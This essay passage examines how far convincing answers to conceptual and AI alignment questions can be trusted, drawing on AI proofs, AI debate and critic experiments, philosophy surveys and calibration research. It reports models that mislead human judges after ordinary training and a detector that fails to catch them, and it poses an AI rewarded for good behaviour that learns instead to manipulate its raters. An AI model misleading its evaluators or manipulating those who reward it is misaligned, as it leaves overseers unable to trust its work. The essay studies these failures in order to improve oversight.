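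None of these studies shows that training on approval caused the problems. The models may be worse at open-ended research than at writing it up. Either way, readers can no longer take a polished report as a sign that someone competent has thought the matter through.

### Where readers don't need to be convinced

Persuasion matters little in AI mathematics when a computer can check every step. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the checked version while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased. Other people could rely on the result without being convinced by the written argument, or even seeing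 it. Without such a check, AI proofs can be persuasive but wrong, like other AI writing, and Bowkis and colleagues cite examples from earlier models.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and its performance on open-ended ones. If they are right, AI's successes in mathematics are a poor guide to how well it will do conceptual research. Those successes may even make readers too trusting, since a system that has proved famous theorems will seem like an authority on philosophy too. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, contrasts AI's checkable mathematical results with the AI systems themselves, which are hard to check. He thinks efforts to check them are falling further behind. Taylor, who runs the company Axiomatic AI, recommends public, standardised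 tests.

People can still check some conceptual work the same way. Church's counterexample to Ayer and the mechanical arm that exposed the flaw in the shutdown formula would have been just as easy to verify if an AI had found them. Asking AI for counterexamples is therefore safer than asking it for satisfying answers. This would help mainly with proposals precise enough to refute, and failing to find a counterexample would not show that a proposal is right.

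### AI critics

A second AI can look for mistakes in arguments that no proof checker can handle. In the earlier example, 5 right drafts and 57 wrong ones felt obvious. If a critic exposed 80% of those wrong drafts and never misled readers about the right ones, about 11 wrong drafts would remain convincing, and the share of convincing drafts that were right would rise from 8% to 30%. If the critic shared most of the author's blind spots and exposed 30% of the wrong drafts, that share would rise to only 11%.

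A 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. Two AI debaters defended opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges could not read. The judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. Wen's team had used questions from the same collection, and in their experiment a single persuasive model misled people. But Khan's debaters could support their claims with quotations that a program checked against the story, so the judges did not rely only on which side sounded better.

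Conceptual arguments often have no text to quote from. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when a hard question is split into smaller ones, someone still has to judge the smaller ones, such as how much an experiment on one AI implies about another. Existing debate methods also have no good way to combine the answers when their errors are related. Epoch's finding that models favour their own work suggests that a critic may share the author's weaknesses, especially if both are copies of the same model.

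### Testing the judges

Carlsmith thinks that people can use the testable part of alignment research to improve how they judge the rest. AI systems could run very many experiments on methods of evaluation, including AI critics. They could also study how a model's behaviour on tasks people judge well relates to its behaviour on tasks they judge badly. If researchers understood that relation, they could partly trust the process that produced an argument even when they could not fully assess the argument itself. Researchers could also look for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal workings.

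Wen's team showed why such tools need realistic tests. They tried a detector that had almost perfectly recognised a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on the models that had become misleading through ordinary training.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of realistic test, one using questions that are easy for an expert but hard for the person judging, and the other using finished research projects that are too recent for the AI to have learned the results. In both cases, someone knows the answer, so researchers could count how often a particular AI's wrong arguments convince a particular kind of reader. This would supply a rate that is missing from Soares's and Yudkowsky's remarks about obviousness. However, the rate might be higher for later models and for problems that have no experts.

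Carlsmith takes some comfort that other fields have the same difficulty. Companies that want AI to do biology or physics research will also need ways to evaluate work they can't easily check, so they have reason to spend money on finding them. He adds that these methods might arrive too late if AI progress speeds up sharply, and that even good AI assistance may have limits. For instance, helping ordinary online workers evaluate new string theory research seems hard to him.

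Kapoor and colleagues would rely less on getting the verdict right. They want a broad set of defences against AI risks, of which alignment is only one, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected. Such defences could limit the harm when people accept a false argument, though they would not make a convincing argument more likely to be true. How much they would help depends on how capable the AI is, and Bowkis's team worries most about an AI powerful enough that one mistaken release could be catastrophic.

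## What separates the answers that held from those that were reopened

Nobody has measured how often convincing answers to conceptual problems turn out to be wrong. The nearest substitute is to look at what became of answers that once seemed final, and the table lists thirteen. Not everyone in the table claimed a complete answer, and Newton and Armstrong each left part of their problem open.

| Answer | Who put it forward | How long it stood | What reopened or confirmed it | External check |
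|---|---|---|---|---|
| A continuous sum theorem | Cauchy, 1821 | 5 years | Abel's series | Counterexample |
| The problems of philosophy are solved | Wittgenstein, 1918 | 11 years | The colour problem | Counterexample |
| Free will is a pseudo-problem | Schlick, around 1930 | About 25 years | Austin's missed putt and similar cases | Only for the definition of "could have" |
| Hidden variables are impossible | Von Neumann, 1932 | 20 years | Bohm's theory | Counterexample |
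| A revised criterion of meaning | Ayer, 1946 | 3 years | Church's construction | Counterexample |
| The transfer rule Beta | Van Inwagen, 1983 | 13 years | The untossed coin | Counterexample, still disputed |
| Updateless decision theory | Dai, 2009 | Up to 15 years | Dai's own list of open problems | None |
| Compensating an AI for shutdown | Armstrong, 2010 | 5 years | The coin and the mechanical arm | Arithmetic |
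| Universal gravitation | Newton, 1687 | 228 years, and still a close approximation | The Earth's shape and Neptune, then Einstein | Observation |
| Light is an electromagnetic wave | Maxwell, early 1860s | Still stands, without the ether | Hertz's waves | Experiment |
| A line has as many points as a square | Cantor, 1877 | Still stands | Dedekind's scrutiny | Proof check |
| The Church–Turing thesis | Church and Turing, 1936 | Still stands | Turing's analysis, and no counterexample in 90 years | Could refute it but not prove it |
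| The classification of finite simple groups | Its leaders, early 1980s | Still stands, after repairs | A computer check in 2026 | Proof check |

Confidence does not distinguish the answers that held from those that were reopened. Wittgenstein was as sure of his answer, which was later reopened, as Gödel was of Turing's, which held. Cantor and Newton were uneasy about answers that also held.

The existence of a check does not separate them either, since someone eventually found a counterexample to most of the answers that fell. This is partly unavoidable, because people can refute an answer only if they have some way to test it. Where they have none, they go on disagreeing, as they do about Newcomb's problem. How soon people ran the check and how much of the answer it covered mattered more. Cantor immediately asked Dedekind to look for gaps, but checking von Neumann's mathematics left his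 assumptions untested.

Exact answers also tended to be refuted sooner. Critics refuted Ayer's criterion, Cauchy's theorem and Armstrong's formula in three to five years. Von Neumann's proof was just as exact and lasted twenty years, but Hermann had identified the doubtful assumption after three.

Eight of the thirteen answers failed or came back into dispute, but we can't infer from this how often such answers fail. People remember all thirteen cases because of how they turned out, and another author could easily have picked thirteen that held or thirteen that failed. Estimating a rate would require a list made before anyone knew the outcomes. For example, one could take every article in a year of a philosophy journal that claims to solve a problem, record how sure its author was, and look for a verdict fifty years later. Many of the questions would probably still have no verdict.

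### How much philosophers have settled

David Hilbert's 1900 list of 23 mathematical problems and Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy* both date from before anyone knew how their problems would turn out. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, the philosopher David Chalmers compares how the two sets fared. By his count in the mid-2010s, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven more. None of Russell's had led to universal agreement, and almost none had come close.

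Chalmers concludes that there has been no "large collective convergence to the truth" on the big questions of philosophy. He measures convergence by how much agreement on an answer grows over a period, and counts it as large if it matches the growth in mathematics and the natural sciences. Since people can come to agree on something false, he has to assume that what scientists come to agree on is at least as likely to be true as what philosophers come to agree on.

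He supports this with a survey that he and David Bourget ran in 2009 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. They put 30 questions to about 2,000 members of 99 leading departments, and about 47% replied. Only one view, that an external world exists and we can know about it, had more than 80% support. On 23 questions, the most popular view had less than 60%. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

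| Question | Views that people accepted or leaned towards | Other replies | Least possible share of side-takers who are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | Realism 82%, scepticism 5%, idealism 4% | 9% | 10% |
| Free will | Compatibilism 59%, free will without determinism 14%, no free will 12% | 15% | 31% |
| Mind | Physical 57%, not wholly physical 27% | 16% | 32% |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes 31%, one box 21% | 47% | 40% |
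| Basis of ethics | Duties 26%, consequences 24%, virtues 18% | 32% | 62% |

On free will, for example, 85% took a side and 59% chose compatibilism. Even if compatibilism is true, the other 26%, or 31% of those who took a side, are wrong. If it is false, the 59% are wrong. Trained philosophers must therefore be wrong fairly often about these questions, unless they mean different things by the same words. Chalmers thinks this happens to a significant extent in debates about free will.

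Bourget and Chalmers did not ask whether an answer felt obvious, so we can't use these figures as the rate missing from the likelihood ratio. Someone who leans towards taking both boxes may still have serious doubts. Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer to Newcomb's problem perfectly clear, but nearly half of the philosophers in the survey chose neither answer. Some of them may just have been unfamiliar with the problem.

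One survey also cannot show whether agreement is growing. Chalmers would like results from 1909 and 1809 too, and predicts that they would show much less convergence than similar surveys of scientists.

He explains the difference by how easily people can reject the premises. Mathematicians and scientists can often reach surprising conclusions from axioms or observations that hardly anyone disputes. Philosophers usually need a further premise, which their opponents can easily deny. Opponents therefore tend to respond to an argument with a more sophisticated version of their view. Many compatibilists, for instance, gave up the simple conditional analysis but remained compatibilists.

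Philosophers agree on some negative results. When Chalmers asked informally online for arguments that nearly all philosophers accept, most of the suggestions were refutations of specific views. Church's argument against Ayer is of this kind.

A common defence of philosophy is that questions leave the subject once people find a reliable way to answer them. Questions about what a procedure can calculate, for example, now belong to logic and computer science. Chalmers accepts that this explains part of the difference, but points out that the biggest question often stays in philosophy. Psychologists have learned a great deal since their field separated from philosophy, but they haven't settled how the mind relates to the body.

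Stoljar is more optimistic in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*. He argues that philosophers have solved many old problems as they were originally stated. Descartes argued that thought could not be physical, relying on the idea that matter is simply extension in space, which geometry lets us understand completely. Later scientists and philosophers decided that matter is something that fills space, and what that something is remains an open question. This removed Descartes's reason for being sure that matter cannot think. Similarly, Hume argued that it is never rational to infer that all emeralds are green from the fact that all observed emeralds have been green. He assumed that the premises of a rational inference must guarantee its conclusion, which hardly any philosopher now accepts.

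In Stoljar's view, people in such cases accept a limit on what can be true, known or reasonably believed, then notice something that seems to exist beyond it, and solve the problem by changing the limit. By this standard, philosophers made progress when they found that the Vienna Circle's criterion of meaning did not work.

Philosophers still argue about consciousness, but Stoljar says they are now asking a different question about the same topic. A historian who shows that the First World War caused the Second has made progress, even though people can still ask what caused the First.

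Stoljar and Chalmers disagree less than they seem to, because Stoljar looks at problems as particular people stated them, while Chalmers looks at agreement on the broad question. Chalmers's measure is more useful for judging the feeling that no question remains, since people who report that feeling usually mean the broad question. For example, a reader may be right that Descartes's argument is finished but wrong to think that nothing about mind and matter is still puzzling.

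Dietrich (2011), in *There Is No Progress in Philosophy*, takes the extreme view that philosophers have made no progress at all. He imagines Aristotle visiting a modern university. Aristotle faints from shock at the physics and biology lectures, but in the metaphysics class he knows exactly what the professor is talking about and raises his hand to correct some mistakes. Dietrich adds that philosophers often assure him that some theory is true, but it is always the one they work on, and these theories contradict one another. He compares philosophers who believe in progress to patients with anosognosia, who may be blind or paralysed and deny it.

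Dietrich's experience with his colleagues is further evidence that people can be sure of incompatible answers. But his diagnosis is hard to test, because anyone who disputes it seems to confirm it. Readers of the *Tractatus* could similarly dismiss any remaining question as a misuse of language. Dietrich also treats the lack of an accepted theory as proof that nothing has improved, ignoring the negative results Chalmers describes. Aristotle would need to learn why Ayer's criterion fails, and much of a modern logic class would be new to him.

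### Whether people can train the feeling

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, gives reasons to doubt that people could learn to have this feeling mainly about true answers. He describes an experiment in which people answered questions about common causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been right 99% of the time but were right only 73% of the time. When they gave odds of at least 10,000 to 1, they were right 85% to 90% of the time. They were right more often when they were more confident, but they greatly overestimated their accuracy. Other studies have found overconfidence among physicists, economists and demographers judging matters in their own fields.

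Trout finds the same confidence on both sides of old scientific disputes. Ptolemy saw no point in looking further into why heavy objects fall, because he considered it clearly established that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. Copernicus, who put the Sun there instead, wrote that "the mind shudders" at the alternatives. Trout therefore thinks overconfidence sustains false beliefs and also helps true ones spread. In his view, feeling confident is a valid sign of understanding only when the explanation is accurate, which is what people wanted to learn from the feeling.

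De Regt (2004), in *Making sense of understanding*, responded to Trout's challenge by defending a practical kind of understanding that helps scientists gain knowledge. *The Epistemic Value of Understanding* develops this position and argues that scientists need theories they find intelligible to achieve their aims. In *Scientific understanding truth or dare*, de Regt goes further and identifies understanding with the skill of using a theory to predict how something will behave. A theory can be intelligible enough for this without being true.

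Trout replied that he had distinguished genuine from counterfeit understanding, and that de Regt had misread him as dismissing both. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places them at opposite ends of a spectrum, with Trout treating understanding as objective and de Regt treating it as context-dependent.

De Regt may well be right that scientists need theories they can work with, but this gives little reason to trust the feeling that an answer is obvious. Skill at making predictions can be trained and tested, but the followers of Ptolemy were skilled at predicting where the planets would appear with a false theory. De Regt accepts that a theory can provide understanding without being true, so even real understanding would not settle whether an answer is true.

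The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein addressed training more directly in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for studying errors of judgment, and Klein for studying experts who decide quickly and well, such as fire commanders. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the situation offers reliable cues to what is true or about to happen, and the expert has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Fire commanders often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts do not, even when they feel sure of their judgments.

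Mathematicians come close to meeting these conditions when they judge whether a proof will work. They see many arguments and often find out which ones fail. A philosopher may work on only a few big problems in a lifetime, and most of the feedback comes from colleagues who don't know the answer either. This kind of practice could teach someone to sense what colleagues will accept, much as training on human ratings can teach an AI what raters will accept. There are probably no regular cues to learn, either. Free will and hidden variables are hard for different reasons, and no one has identified a feature that correct answers to such problems share.

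Alignment researchers are somewhere in between. They may find out within a few years that a formula like Armstrong's has a flaw, but they seldom find out that an informal argument about a future AI was right, at least until that AI exists.

Special exercises might help a little. Trout cites a 1987 study in which Arkes and colleagues eliminated overconfidence by repeatedly giving people carefully prepared feedback, but he notes that scientists get nothing like it. A teacher could try to provide it by showing students old proposals and asking them to guess which ones survived. But students would recognise the famous cases too easily, and few of the obscure ones have a known answer. Students might also become less confident about everything without getting better at telling true answers from false ones. Philosophers seem to go through something like this as they gain experience. Chalmers writes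 that they stop expecting arguments to produce agreement and start to call an argument good if it has some force.

In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, calls philosophy an "interminable debate", which helps explain why feedback is so scarce. Mathematicians can end a dispute by producing a proof, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing mistakes, but in philosophy there may be no number of rounds that is always enough. Dai compares this to a variant of Turing's machine that can change what it has already written. The machine solves a problem if it eventually stops making changes and leaves the right answer on its tape, but someone watching can never tell whether it has made its last change. Similarly, a person whose answer feels final can't tell whether it will later be revised.

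Dai also divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how we do both in response to the arguments we have seen. Judges who seem reliable today may therefore be using standards they would later reject. There are several other ways to test an answer while the debate continues, but each has a weakness.

### Building and breaking proposals

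*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (Demski, 2022) describes a method in which a "Builder" proposes a plan and a "Breaker" tries to find fault with it. Demski, an alignment researcher, took the method from a document about getting AI systems to reveal what they know, and considers it close to ordinary philosophical practice. The Builder states as few assumptions as possible, makes each one plausible, and argues step by step that the plan is safe. The Breaker can respond by describing either a plausible situation in which an assumption is false, or a situation in which all the assumptions are true and the plan still fails. The Builder then repairs the argument or adds an assumption, and they repeat the process.

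For example, the Builder might propose teaching an AI good behaviour by rewarding it. The Breaker can reply that the rewards fit two lessons equally well, "behave well" and "do whatever gets rewarded". An AI that learned the second lesson might try to manipulate the people who give the rewards. This objection applies to many plans, so Demski thinks any sound plan for AI safety has to deal with it.

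The arguments should become more detailed as the work goes on. If the Breaker can find only a small technical fault, Demski takes this as a good sign, because the Breaker would have found a simpler objection to a clearly hopeless plan. Demski also suggests counting how many assumptions could fail without destroying the case for safety. Suppose three separate arguments rely on assumptions A and B, B and C, and A and C. If any one assumption is false, one argument still holds, but if two are false, none does, so the safety margin is one. Demski warns that people can inflate this number by accepting weak arguments.

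The method makes people look for faults when they might otherwise be satisfied and stop. It can work even on one's own ideas, since Armstrong was among the people who published the flaws in the compensation formula. But a plan can also survive because the Breaker lacks imagination. *An exercise to build intuitions on AGI risk* cites Schneier's law from computer security, that anyone can create a system they can't break themselves. Authors should therefore ask other people to try. Those people need a reason to spend time on it, and finding a flaw may earn them less credit than proposing a solution. Someone also has to listen to them, and hardly anyone listened to Hermann.

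A reader of Demski's essay objected that the method can lead researchers away from good ideas. If an AI were rewarded for approaching a diamond, the reader argued, it might under the right conditions come to value diamonds and never learn to pursue the reward itself, and experiments could help show whether it does. A researcher who assumes that the AI will pursue the reward may abandon a simple plan for complicated ones that are less likely to work. Demski replied that the Builder can make this argument, and that researchers should return to abandoned ideas when others get stuck. The method is still limited, because an objection to a practical plan matters only if it is realistic enough, and people have to judge that for themselves. Abel's series, by contrast, refuted Cauchy's theorem as it stood, however rare such series might be.

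### Full explanations and independent agreement

Another test is to write out the whole explanation. This can expose gaps, as it did for the people who tried to explain household devices, and it gives critics something definite to examine. But a false explanation can be just as complete as a true one.

Trout describes a trick that shows how easily people explain things that aren't true. You tell a colleague that, in a well-known experiment, each bystander was more likely to help a person in trouble when more bystanders were present. The colleague will probably explain why this is obvious. Then you reveal that the experimenters found the opposite. Authors can test their own answers in a similar way, by trying to explain the opposite. If that is just as easy, their ability to explain the answer is not much evidence for it.

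Agreement between people who worked separately can be better evidence, because they are less likely to have made the same mistake. Trout quotes the physicist Jean Perrin, who argued in 1913 that molecules almost certainly exist because very different experiments had led to the same figures. Unrelated errors would seldom produce nearly the same number. Conceptual questions often have only a few possible answers, so agreement on them is weaker evidence. Two people who guess at random between one box and two will agree half the time. Agreement is stronger evidence when people independently give the same detailed reason, as Hermann and Bell did when they objected to von Neumann's rule about averages.

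Philosophers also rarely form their views independently. In the mid-twentieth century, W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between sentences true because of what their words mean and sentences true because of how the world is. The distinction was unpopular for decades afterwards, and Chalmers thinks this was partly due to Quine's power in the profession and his influence on graduate students. In the 2009 survey, 65% of respondents accepted the distinction and 27% rejected it. The earlier agreement was therefore a poor guide even to what philosophers would later think.

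One of Dai's readers suggested using agreement on a larger scale. Researchers could build many models of philosophical reasoning, keep improving them, and begin to trust the results if the models continued to agree with one another and with careful human reasoning. Dai replied that the models might all fail on some class of problems that nobody had yet thought of, and so nobody would test for it.

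### Formal definitions and new results

Putting an idea into mathematics stops its meaning from shifting during an argument and lets other people work out consequences its author did not foresee, as Church did with Ayer's criterion. But the formal definition may not capture the idea people cared about.

*Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (Shimi, 2021) begins with a researcher whose answer "just clicked" and then fell apart, perhaps because a colleague found a weak point or people disagreed about what the words meant. The researcher misses the certainty of theoretical computer science, Shimi's former field, and fills the next notebook with equations. Shimi warns that people in this mood tend to grab a convenient definition and study its properties without checking whether it fits the original idea, and admits having done so with "goal-directedness", roughly the extent to which a system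 acts as if it were pursuing a goal.

Mathematicians may also bring the wrong standards. Shimi observes that most successful work of this kind uses fairly simple mathematics, and that an elegant or very general definition can leave out a detail that matters. People trained in philosophy or social science often have the opposite problem, and Shimi encourages them to build more mathematical models.

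One of Shimi's readers recommended testing a definition against at least three uses of the concept, and another added that the uses should be as independent as possible. A definition of "goal", for example, might have to make sense for a thermostat, a cat and a government. This test makes it harder to accept a definition just because it is convenient, but someone still has to decide which uses matter and whether the definition fits them.

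A formal version of an idea must stay close to the informal one but differ from it enough to teach people something, a difficulty that Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) examine in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*. Turing's definition met both requirements, since it convinced Gödel that it fitted the informal idea and also led to the discovery that no procedure can solve some problems.

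Results like this provide a further test of an answer. Trout argues that an explanation is good if it can sustain progress towards more accurate theories, whether or not anyone finds it satisfying. New results are especially good evidence if people who reject the answer have to accept them anyway. Huygens would have had to admit that Neptune was where Newton's law predicted. By contrast, a theorem about what updateless agents would do cannot persuade someone who doubts that people should reason like updateless agents.

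False ideas can lead to true results too. Maxwell, for example, found his equations while he still believed in the ether. New results can therefore support the part of an answer that produced them without supporting the rest. They can also take a long time to arrive. Astronomers found Neptune 159 years after Newton published the *Principia*, but developers deciding whether an AI is safe to release may have only months.
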